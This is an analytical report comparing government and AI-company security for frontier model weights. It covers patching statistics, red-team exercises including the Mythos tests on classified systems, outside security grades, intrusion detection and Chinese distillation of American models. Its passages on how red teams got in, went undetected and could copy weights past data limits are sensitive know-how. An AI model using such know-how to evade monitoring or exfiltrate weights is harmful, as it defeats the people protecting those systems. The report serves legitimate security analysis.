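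So agencies that were under orders did better than the average organisation that wasn't. Part of the difference may have come from CISA's help rather than the orders, since CISA also scans agencies' systems and reminds them of overdue fixes. The comparison group included schools and small businesses, and doing better than them doesn't show that an agency could match Google. Bitsight could also only measure what was visible from the internet, and it has a commercial interest in showing that slow patching is common.

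Another way to estimate the order's effect is to compare listed flaws with unlisted ones. CISA announced in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days sooner on average, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. But organisations in general also fixed listed flaws faster, in a median of 174 days compared with 621 for others, according to Bitsight's data. The listed flaws were under attack, which is a good reason to fix them even without an order. The deadline probably explains only part of the difference CISA reported.

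Other measurements favour the private sector. Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, reported in 2025 that public bodies took an average of 315 days to fix half of the flaws in their applications, against 252 days for all its customers. Those customers are not a random sample of either sector. Veracode's figures also cover software that organisations write or commission, whereas Bitsight mostly looked at products that organisations had bought.

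Figures on the leading technology companies are rarer. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, published the average time makers took to fix the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021. Google took 44 days and Microsoft 83. The two companies again differ a great deal, though a Google team measured the times. The figures cover the time to write a fix, not the time to install it across a company's own network.

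None of this applies much to zero-days, which have no fix to install. Fast patching mainly removes the easier ways in, and an attacker who has to use a zero-day instead risks revealing it.

### Wartime secrecy orders on patents

Audits and scans measure defences. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) measured whether a government can stop technical knowledge from spreading, which is closer to the result people want for AI.

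In 1940 the US Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from the military and other wartime agencies, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. An inventor under an order could not publish the idea or apply for a patent abroad, and from 1941 risked up to two years in prison for doing so. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and cancelled nearly all of them in November 1945.

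Gross identified about 8,500 of the applications in government archives. To test whether the inventions stayed secret, he collected words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, which he treated as signs of new ideas, and tracked how often each appeared in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents appeared about as rarely as words from other patents. After the war ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. If the ideas had been reaching print during the war, the rise should have begun earlier.

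Patents that were kept secret for longer also led to less later work. Later patents were 15 per cent more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945, which typically stayed hidden for less than a year, than one filed in 1940. Words from secret chemical patents were also less likely to appear in DuPont's product catalogues until about 1949. Later work fell most among inventors who were not doing war research for the government, which suggests that contractors could still learn from one another.

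This is good evidence that a government can keep thousands of technical ideas out of public view for several years. It is much weaker evidence about spies, because a Soviet agent who copied a radar design would not have published it in a book. Gross also left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, whose secrets are known to have reached Moscow. Wartime security also relied on press censorship and a mostly cooperative public, so the effect of the orders is hard to isolate.

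The study is often better evidence for partnership with private firms than for government custody. The government judged which inventions were sensitive and ordered them kept secret, but the secrets mostly stayed with the firms and individuals who had invented them. By the spring of 1945, inventors had offered fewer than half of the secret inventions to the government for its use. Patents are also more like algorithmic insights than model weights, because patents and insights contain ideas that others can build on. A similar order might slow the spread of AI techniques and hinder some research, but it would do little to stop a hacker from copying model weights.

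### Why reported totals mislead

The number of breaches an organisation reports depends on how many happen, how many it finds and how many of those it discloses. Suppose an agency suffers 10 intrusions in a year, and finds and discloses 80 per cent of them, while a company suffers 20, and finds and discloses 30 per cent. The public hears of 8 intrusions at the agency and 6 at the company, so the company looks safer even though it had twice as many intrusions.

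The number of attempts can change the picture again:

| Invented figures | Agency | Company, few attempts | Company, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 500 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Successful intrusions | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Share found and disclosed | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Intrusions the public hears of | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 2% | 10% | 0.5% |

If the company faced 200 attempts, its defences were five times as likely to fail as the agency's. If it faced 4,000, they were only a quarter as likely to fail. In both cases, the public would see 8 breaches at the company and 6 at the agency.

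Analysts could correct for unreported intrusions by dividing each side's total by the share it found and disclosed, but nobody knows those shares, and the result depends heavily on the guess. A company that reports six intrusions has had 10 if it finds and discloses 60 per cent of them, but 30 if it finds and discloses 20 per cent.

Reporting laws widen the gap between the two sides' totals, because agencies must report even small incidents to CISA, while listed companies need only disclose breaches that are material to investors. The rules written for AI also have gaps. As passed in 2025, California's law on frontier developers requires them to tell the state about a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a report on stolen weights within days, but signing the code is voluntary and the report goes to regulators,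 not the public. A quiet theft by an intelligence service might therefore never appear in any public count.

States don't attack everyone equally, either. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2024 suggests that they target technology firms more than governments, even though agencies hold military and diplomatic secrets. Of the state-backed activity that Microsoft saw against its customers, 24 per cent was aimed at information technology firms and 12 per cent at governments. Attackers may have targeted many of those firms to reach the firms' own customers. Microsoft also can't see attacks on networks that don't use its products, including many of the most secret ones, so the true shares may be very different.

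### From averages to one guarded file

An average is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known about a system, but it is nearly useless for a system known to be exceptional. If 99 agencies each have a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing an important file and one sealed facility has a 0.1 per cent chance, the average is 9.9 per cent, which overstates the facility's risk about a hundredfold. An average can also understate risk, as it could if someone assumed that an AI start-up is safe because technology firms patch quickly on average.

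Averaging scores within one organisation also hides weak areas. An agency that scored 5 in nine areas and 1 in the tenth would average 4.6, well above the level OMB considers effective, but a thief would target the tenth. The EPA was a milder case, since it received a good overall grade in its audit but had a tool that let sensitive data out.

The public figures also leave out the places where a government would most likely keep weights. GAO excluded the Defense Department from its performance analysis because the data are classified, and no public dataset counts attempts against classified networks. The FISMA record is therefore not evidence either way about whether a classified network could protect a weight file.

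The record is more useful for judging a plan that relies on a civilian department. A new facility might have excellent equipment and still inherit the department's habits, such as leaving the same audit findings open for years or not reading a contractor's security reports. GAO's November 2026 recommendations are especially relevant because they concern high-value assets. GAO asked the Agriculture and Commerce departments to document how far those assets had progressed towards zero trust. Commerce has housed the government office that tests frontier AI models, so a developer asked to give that office a copy of its weights would have good reason to request an audit of the specific machines that would hold them.

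## Security tests and outside assessments

An auditor can check that an agency has sensible policies, and a scanner can find missing security patches. Red teams go further by attacking the system. Agencies and companies both use red teams but publish few of the results.

### How the rules of a test affect the result

A red team knows what it did, so if it copies a file undetected, the organisation learns of a weakness that would not appear in a breach record. The team can also count its failed attempts and calculate its success rate, which can't be calculated from breach totals.

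The result depends heavily on where the team starts. Many tests start by giving the team an ordinary employee's account, on the assumption that a real attacker would eventually get one. This saves time but measures only the inner defences. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider has a 5 per cent chance of getting into a sealed government facility and, once inside, an 80 per cent chance of reaching the weights, while the chances at a company are 50 per cent and 20 per cent. A team that starts inside would succeed four times as often at the facility as at the company. But an attacker who starts outside would have a 4 per cent chance at the facility (0.05 × 0.8) and a 10 per cent chance at the company (0.5 × 0.2).

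The length of a test matters just as much, because a team with a 5 per cent chance of success each week will succeed in about 10 per cent of two-week tests but 93 per cent of year-long ones. In 2022 a CISA red team attacked a large operator of critical infrastructure at the operator's request. The operator had a mature security programme but never noticed the team, even when the team tried to trigger a response. Multifactor login kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for reaching another but ran out of time, so that system passed the test, although a foreign intelligence service would have carried on.

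The rules also forbid much of what a state would do. A red team can't threaten an employee's relatives or tamper with chips on their way to a data centre, and it usually has to avoid damaging live systems. Defenders who know about the test may also watch more carefully than usual. A successful attack is therefore good evidence of a weakness, unless the team started with unrealistic access, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of strength, especially against the attackers in RAND's top class, who may have several years and up to $1 billion.

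### Tests of weapons and of a civilian agency

The best-known government results are now old. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017 of weapons under development. Testers found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons, often with simple tools. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

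Some defenders had the information they needed but did not use it. In one test, the warning system correctly reported the intrusion, but its operators had stopped paying attention because it always showed a warning. The guards at Y-12 had similarly learned to ignore their sensors.

Officials responsible for the weapons told GAO that their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. That criticism was partly fair, because testers sometimes started with access that an enemy would first have to gain. But the testers had only days or weeks, and GAO noted that a real enemy could take much longer. The officials' confidence is a reason to be cautious about relying on an agency's own description of a classified system.

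The Pentagon's operational test office was slightly more encouraging in its report for 2018. It wrote that red teams were having more difficulty getting into some military networks and staying there, but judged that the defences were not improving faster than the attackers. In 2021 GAO found that the Pentagon was testing weapons more, but that three of the five weapons contracts it examined had included no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. The test office lost much of its capacity to check security in May 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut its staff by about half, to 46 people.

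A more recent test was closer to what a spy would do. In early 2023 CISA's red team began an unannounced attack on a civilian agency that CISA has not named, imitating a patient state attacker. The team got in through a web server on which the agency had not installed an available fix. When it couldn't get from there to the office network, it tricked an employee into letting it in. It then found poorly protected administrator credentials, took control of the office network, and used the agency's trusted connections to reach another federal organisation.

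The agency didn't notice the intrusion for five months, long enough to copy a two-terabyte file of model weights six times even at one megabyte per second. During that time, the team told a few trusted contacts at the agency about the unpatched server, but the agency took more than two weeks to patch it and didn't investigate it thoroughly enough to find the intrusion. CISA blamed scattered logs, poor communication between the agency's teams, and too much reliance on lists of traces left by known attackers, which are little use for detecting a new one.

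CISA's test is strong evidence about that agency because the team started from outside and the staff had no warning. It is weaker evidence about civilian agencies in general because CISA described only one case in detail and may have chosen it for its lessons. The infrastructure operator also failed to detect CISA's team, so poor detection is not limited to government.

### Mythos and the classified systems

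At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations, mostly through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

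The Economist quoted Warner in an article about Mythos, and social media users turned the quotation into a story that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, replied that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

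Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, then passed on an American official's account. The official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red team exercise on internal networks. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* includes a similar account, which an official gave to the Associated Press. According to that official, Anthropic and American intelligence agencies ran the tests together, and Mythos identified flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time.

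Both accounts are anonymous and may come from the same person. The official had a reason to play down the result, and Warner, who was arguing for compulsory testing of AI models before release, had a reason to play it up. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Both sides accept at least that Mythos found flaws quickly, so that version is safer to believe.

Nobody has disclosed the conditions that would show how serious the result was:

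- whether Mythos started outside the networks, inside them with an ordinary account, or with copies of the software's source code;
- how much of the work human experts and other tools did;
- whether defenders were watching and could respond;
- which systems it tested, since "our" could mean the NSA's systems or the whole government's;
- whether anyone used the flaws to reach secret files, and whether those files could have left the network.

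eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* also leaves open whether the NSA already knew of the flaws that Mythos found in earlier trials. A list of old flaws that the agency had decided to tolerate would be less alarming than a list of new ones.

Where the exercise started probably matters most. A foreign hacker would first need an insider, an infected device or some other way across the gap between the internet and a classified network. If the exercise began inside the classified network, it measured what would happen after a hacker had crossed that gap. The result would then be evidence of weakness against insiders such as Snowden and Schulte, and against malicious software that arrives on a flash drive, but it would provide little evidence of how often foreign hackers get that far. If Mythos crossed the gap by itself, the result would be much worse for the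 government, but nothing in the official's account suggests that it did.

Even the mild version weakens the case for treating a classified network as safe because the government runs it. The systems presumably followed the strict government rules that RAND copied for level 5, yet they still had flaws that a model could find in hours. This doesn't show that company networks are safer, because the NSA very probably uses some of the same commercial software, and no company has published the result of a similar exercise on the machines that hold its model weights.

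In June 2026 the American government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic complied by suspending access to them for all customers. The official whom Joshi cited said that the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos under Project Glasswing and no longer could. A person who spoke to Defense One thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under other arrangements. If it couldn't, the red teams had no way to use the same model to check whether their repairs had worked.

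### Grades for OpenAI and Anthropic

No one has published a red team's account of an attempt to steal weights from a frontier developer. The closest thing is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes these grades to two people familiar with the matter. The reviews are not public.

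Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below what they would need against China. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), to improve, they would have to isolate their systems, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information, which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match what they said about the risks, and wanted the government to make them do more.

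Anthropic reasonably objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Outsiders can interview former staff, read policies and study past incidents, but they can't see whether a limit on outgoing data works or how many people can copy a weight file. They might miss good defences that the company keeps secret, or a forgotten account like the one that let Russian spies into Microsoft. The lack of access therefore makes the grade less certain, but doesn't show that it is too low.

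One grade for a whole company also hides differences inside it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the grades describe the companies, not particular models. A developer might keep an unreleased model on a few closely guarded machines while serving an older one from thousands of rented chips. An intelligence service would want the unreleased model, which could be better or worse protected than the company's grade suggests.

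Anthropic's statements about its own security are more useful than its objection. Faisal describes an August 2026 risk report in which the company wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, or for anything stronger. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several zero-days into a new attack, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop these attackers, and that it was investing heavily in being able to do so.

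Anthropic therefore disputes how the assessors reached their grade but agrees that it can't reliably stop a capable state, which is the conclusion that matters most here. The remaining disagreement is about whether it fully meets level 3, which depends largely on insiders. RAND's example of an insider at that level is a disgruntled employee. Anthropic could still meet the level if it excludes only highly trained agents with unusual access from its standard, but not if it also excludes many ordinary engineers, as Greenblatt feared when the company narrowed that standard in 2025.

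This admission is the best available evidence about any developer's security level, because companies seldom gain by admitting weakness. But Anthropic has argued publicly that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and saying that every developer falls short supports that argument. Anthropic also knows much less about its competitors' defences than about its own.

### Older assessments and Google's silence

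Earlier outside estimates were similar. The 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most developers at levels 2 to 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. In the more recent *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the newsletter writer attacksurfaceai described frontier developers' security as roughly equivalent to level 3. These estimates are weak evidence of how much developers have improved, because different people made them without a shared method, and a company can improve a great deal within one level.

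Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies on AI, interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers in 2024 and concluded that some had very weak protection against espionage, according to The Washington Times (2024). Interviews can reveal habits that no policy document would mention, such as shared passwords or unlocked doors. They also attract people who are unhappy with their employer, and Gladstone had already called for strong government intervention in a report for the State Department. Its findings are plausible for early 2024, but security at these young companies may have changed in the two years since.

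Google's security is the hardest to grade, and the case for the companies depends heavily on it. The grades in the Financial Times covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives RAND's levels as targets. The 2025 version recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. Google does not appear to have stated which level its systems meet now.

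In a 2022 video series, Google's red team described how it had once stolen the plans for Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, by sending employees a gift that attacked any computer they plugged it into. The attack worked despite Google's expert defenders. It took place before Google made security keys compulsory, so it doesn't show how well the company would resist such an attack today. It does suggest that Google tests itself seriously, though Google chose which exercise to make public, and the stolen plans no longer mattered by then.

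### No common test

In the public record, no agency and technology company have faced the same attack under the same rules. The known tests differ in nearly every condition that affects the result:

| Test | Starting point | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons under development, 2012–17 | Varied, sometimes inside | Days to weeks | Serious flaws in nearly all |
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Outside | Fixed period | Wide access, but two sensitive systems held |
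| Civilian agency, 2023 | Outside | Five months unnoticed | Control of the main office network |
| Classified systems and Mythos, 2026 | Not public | Hours | Flaws found, extent disputed |
| Google's red team and the Glass plans | Outside the target's computers | Not public | Plans stolen |

CISA used similar methods on the agency and the infrastructure operator, so those two tests are the most comparable. But the operator was not a leading technology company, and neither organisation was protecting anything like a file of AI model weights.

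Public rewards for finding flaws don't provide a common test either. In 2016 the Pentagon invited about 1,400 vetted hackers to attack five of its public websites. The first report of a flaw arrived after 13 minutes, and 138 reports were valid. Google runs a permanent reward programme and paid out nearly $12 million in 2024. More reports may result from weaker software, bigger rewards or more software to search. Neither programme tests whether hackers can steal the organisation's most valuable secret.

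### What a fair test would involve

A test designed to settle the matter could use a decoy: a file of random numbers as large as a real weight file, which would be worthless to anyone who stole it. It might run as follows:

1. A government facility and a company each store a decoy where they would store real weights, under the same controls. Each also runs a harmless model for the same number of users, so that neither can win by locking its machines away.
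2. One independent team attacks both, with the same budget, tools and deadline. It starts outside.
3. After a fixed period, the team receives an ordinary employee's account at each place, whether or not it has already got in. This separates the outer defences from the inner ones.
4. A few volunteers on each staff play insiders, some with routine access and some with high-level access. Only a handful of senior people know about the test.
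5. Referees record how much of the decoy leaves, when the defenders notice, and whether they stop the rest.

This test would show which side protects the file better, but the policy dispute is mainly about whether a company is safer with government help. So the test would need a third participant, the same company or a very similar one, with government-vetted staff and secret warnings about attackers' methods. If the company did much better with that help, the government facility's score would hardly matter to the dispute.

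No red team could spend $1 billion or legally bribe a real employee. Referees could partly make up for this by giving the team a working way through one layer of the defences, as if it had bought a zero-day, and seeing whether the other layers held. RAND assumes they would when it recommends eight independent layers at level 5. Hardware tampering is harder to imitate, though the referees could add a few altered but harmless parts to a delivery and see whether anyone found them.

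A single attempt on each organisation would prove very little. Even if ten attempts on an organisation all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 26 per cent, because at that rate ten attempts in a row would fail one time in 20. If three of ten attempts succeeded against the agency and one of ten against the company, the difference could be due to chance. Two equally secure organisations that suffered four thefts between them would show at least that large a gap in the company's favour about 29 per cent of the time. AI models such as Mythos could make repeated digital attacks much cheaper, but they can't test guards or job interviews.

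A neutral referee would also be hard to find. The NSA has the expertise, but it is a government agency, and a commercial testing firm may hope to sell its services to both sides. Each side would hesitate to show its defences to people who might later work for the other, or to publish results that attackers could use to find weaknesses.

Britain has dealt with similar problems in banking through CBEST, a scheme the Bank of England introduced in 2014. Approved testers use intelligence about real attackers to attack banks' live systems. Regulators see each bank's results but publish only general findings, without names. The British government has adapted the scheme for its own departments as GBEST. A similar scheme for model weights could wait until each participant had repaired its flaws, then publish, without naming the participant, what share of the decoy got out and how many days passed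 before anyone noticed.

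## Who detects state intrusions first

Defenders can discover an intruder by monitoring their own systems or by watching the attacker. Companies do most of the system monitoring because they own or supply most of the machines. Governments are the main ones watching attackers, since much of that work would be a crime if a company did it.

### Watching systems and watching attackers

Defenders start with a system's logs, the automatic records of who logged in, which programs ran and where data went. Software checks the logs against rules and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Analysts also hunt for intruders when no alert has gone off. The State Department detected the Chinese group in its email in 2023 with an alert its own staff had written. These methods fail on machines that keep no logs, and they work badly if an intruder has deleted the logs.

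A government can watch an attacker by intercepting messages, paying an informant or seizing a server the attacker rented. In 2014 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD broke into the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, it also got into a security camera near the group's office and could see who came and went. The Dutch watched the group attack the State Department and warned the Americans. An agency with such access can learn of a break-in even if the victim's alerts never go off.

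American law generally forbids companies from breaking into other people's computers, even to find out what a thief has taken. But hackers use commercial email, rented servers and AI models, and the companies providing these services can study how hackers use them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it linked to the Chinese state using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully.

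Companies also monitor far more machines than agencies do. Microsoft counted more than 100 trillion security signals a day in 2025. That figure measures volume rather than quality, but no American agency is allowed to collect comparable data from private networks in the United States. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, so hackers can avoid much of its surveillance by renting servers inside the country, as the Russians did in the SolarWinds campaign.

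### Who found the largest campaigns

| Campaign | Attacker | Who found it | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | FireEye, a security firm and one of the victims | About nine months |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | China | Microsoft, perhaps together with American agencies | At least five years in some networks |
| Salt Typhoon, made public in 2024 | China | CISA or Microsoft (accounts differ) | Up to two years |
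| SharePoint servers, 2025 | China | Eye Security, a Dutch firm | About 11 days |
| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | China | Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns | 393 days on average |
| Attacks using Claude, 2025 | China | Anthropic | Not public |
| QTFY, made public in 2026 | Group linked to China | Not public | Not public |

This table probably overstates how well companies do, because a security firm that finds a state campaign has a commercial reason to announce it, while an intelligence agency often has good reason to keep quiet.

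The best-known state intrusion that a company detected first is the SolarWinds attack. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the Russians then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. In late 2020, staff at the security firm FireEye noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account without the employee's knowledge. They found an intruder who had stolen the tools FireEye used to simulate attacks on its clients, then examined Orion's code and discovered the backdoor. The government's intrusion detection system had missed it because the system looked for traces of known attacks.

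The agencies had one earlier chance to discover the intrusion. Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from an Orion server in May 2020, about six months before FireEye's discovery. The department called in Microsoft and Mandiant, which FireEye then owned, and SolarWinds' engineers also investigated, but neither the department nor the three companies found the backdoor.

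Volt Typhoon is a Chinese group that breaks into power, water and communications networks, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a war. Microsoft's researchers first saw traces of the group in 2021 while investigating an attack on the port of Houston, according to Tom's Hardware. Microsoft and the NSA published warnings on the same day in May 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported Microsoft's estimate that the group had been active since mid-2021. The group mostly used real employees' accounts and tools already on the victims' machines, which Microsoft warned would make it hard to detect. The same technique would also suit someone stealing model weights, because an intruder who opens a weight file from a researcher's account looks much like the researcher.

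Accounts conflict over who first detected Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and may have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, said the agency's threat hunters saw the group first, on federal networks. "We saw this before we understood it was Salt Typhoon," she said, according to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*. But GeekWire relayed a New York Times report that officials thought the telecoms might still not know about the hack if Microsoft's researchers hadn't spotted unusual activity.

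Both accounts may be true. In CISA's *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*, Easterly wrote that the agency's sighting and tips from industry had enabled investigators to obtain copies of servers the hackers were renting. Those copies revealed the breadth of the campaign and helped the government identify victims. No telecom could have done this alone, because getting the copies took legal powers, but the government also needed clues from people watching ordinary networks.

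A CISA official later claimed that none of the victims had detected the group. T-Mobile disagrees, saying it noticed suspicious behaviour on its routers and removed the intruders before they reached customer data (Fortune, 2024). The campaign was already in the news when T-Mobile announced this, so its staff may have known better what to look for than the earlier victims did.

Private firms also found most of the large campaigns of 2025. Eye Security spotted an attack on one client's SharePoint server, which stores shared documents, then scanned the internet and found dozens of other victims. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that Chinese hackers install on network equipment and similar devices, many of which can't run ordinary security software. CISA obtained a sample while helping a victim, according to DefendEdge's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Use BRICKSTORM Malware Across Public Sector*. The hackers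 had been inside the victim's network for about 17 months.

The government may be doing better than this list suggests. In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the military's cyber force warned about QTFY, a hacking group that had been operating since 2018. They named the group's internal products and described its dealings with freelance hackers (NSA 2026). Some of this information could have come from seized machines or careless posts online, but the agencies might also have learned it by spying on the group.

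### How long intruders stay

The most widely quoted figures on detection come from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for its clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that the median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days for intrusions investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who get remote technical jobs under false names, an insider threat that AI developers also have to worry about.

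Spies go undetected longer partly because they choose machines that are rarely monitored. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points to routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which typically lack the monitoring software found on laptops and servers. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days. If one of them finds a BRICKSTORM intruder who has been inside for 393 days, it deleted the record of how the intruder got in about ten months earlier.

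A limit on outgoing data is less effective when intruders have this much time. In 122 days, an intruder could copy a two-terabyte weight file at about a fifth of the one megabyte per second in the earlier example, and in 393 days at about a seventeenth. A developer would therefore need to set a much lower limit or have someone add up the outgoing data over many months.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases. Outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14 per cent, usually to demand money. Outsiders include security firms and business partners as well as the police, so the government accounts for only part of the 34 per cent. Among cases the attackers didn't announce, victims found about 60 per cent and outsiders about 40 per cent, though the split for espionage alone could be quite different.

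Intruders went undetected for a median of 25 days in breaches that outsiders reported, compared with nine days in those that victims found themselves, according to a summary on longform.social. This doesn't prove that outsiders are slower, because they usually report a breach only when the victim's own staff have missed it, so their cases are harder.

Mandiant's sample is also limited to organisations that discovered a problem and hired Mandiant to deal with it. Technology companies were the largest group, at 17 per cent, but a firm like Google or Microsoft has its own investigators, and an intelligence agency is very unlikely to let an outside firm publish statistics on its classified networks. The sample leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, which may be the longest. If defenders found six of ten intrusions after two weeks and never found the other four, the published median would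 still be two weeks.

### What agencies tell companies

A direct warning to a victim is the most useful thing an agency can offer. In November 2023 the FBI phoned the manager of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and said that Volt Typhoon was in its network. The group had been there for more than 300 days. The utility probably wouldn't have found the intrusion without the call.

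Victims don't always act on government warnings. When an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 about Russian hackers, the technician who took the call wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI. The committee didn't bring in a security firm until the following spring. A frontier developer would presumably take the FBI more seriously, but it would still need someone who could tell whether a caller was genuine and had the authority to act.

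Agencies also publish joint advisories, which describe a hacking group's methods and list traces that defenders can search for. Advisories are free and reach thousands of organisations, but attackers can also read them and change their methods. They can also be too general. In *‘Whatever we did was not enough’*, a former official told CyberScoop that CISA had warned about the flaws Salt Typhoon would exploit, but that the warnings were vague and not aimed at telecoms.

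Classified briefings can go into more detail, but only for people with clearances. An executive can't simply pass classified details to an engineer without a clearance, even if the engineer is the one who could use them. Around the autumn of 2023, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, briefed telecom and technology executives on how deeply Chinese hackers had penetrated American infrastructure. TechRadar's *Salt Typhoon attacks may have hit more US firms than previously thought*, citing The Wall Street Journal, dates the start of the telecom attack to about the same time. The executives had heard about the general danger, yet most of their companies failed to find the hackers in their own networks.

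### Why warnings arrive late

American officials began investigating Salt Typhoon in late spring 2024, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Some of the largest telecoms first learned the name from The Wall Street Journal in September. A CISA official told CyberScoop that the agency had apologised to the companies for this, but that the government has to check its facts before telling a company it is a victim. By late September officials were notifying victims every day. Several agencies then contacted the same companies at once, which kept staff on the phone when they should have been removing the hackers.

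Checking facts is a sensible reason to wait. Protecting a source or an operation is harder to weigh, because the delay harms the victim, who doesn't know about it. In July 2021 the FBI obtained the key to files that a Russian criminal gang had locked at hundreds of businesses. The FBI held the key back for almost three weeks, partly to avoid alerting the gang to an operation the bureau was planning. The gang disappeared before the operation took place.

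In an older case, American codebreakers reading Soviet messages identified Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall as spies, but only years after the two had given the Soviet Union secrets about the atomic bomb. Fuchs confessed and went to prison. Hall never faced trial, partly because using the evidence in court would have revealed the codebreaking, although a Soviet agent had already told Moscow about it.

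An agency would face the same choice if an informant in a foreign intelligence service told it that a developer's weights had been stolen. If the developer suddenly changed its passwords or dismissed an engineer, the thieves might guess that someone had betrayed them. The agency might therefore wait before warning the developer, and the thieves could copy the next model in the meantime.

Governments can also delay a company's own disclosures. In August 2025 F5, an American firm whose equipment manages traffic on many large networks, learned that a state attacker had been in its systems for a long time and had taken some of its source code. The Justice Department allowed F5 to postpone disclosure, and the company announced the breach in October.

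### Who first saw Chinese firms copying American models

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Their joint advisory (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

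American companies had already reported much of this. Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024, according to Just Security. In February 2026, seven months before the advisory, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month, according to Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026). The White House followed with a memo in April.

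Anthropic used its own records to trace some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The agencies' advisory contains details that would be hard to get from a developer's records alone. The agencies listed which skills each Chinese firm had copied and which of its own models it had used them for. They also described tools that the firms used to check whether an American developer was secretly degrading its answers. These details suggest that the agencies had a source inside the firms or access to their systems, but they may also have relied on what the developers told them. Anthropic had been sharing technical evidence with the authorities since at least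 February.

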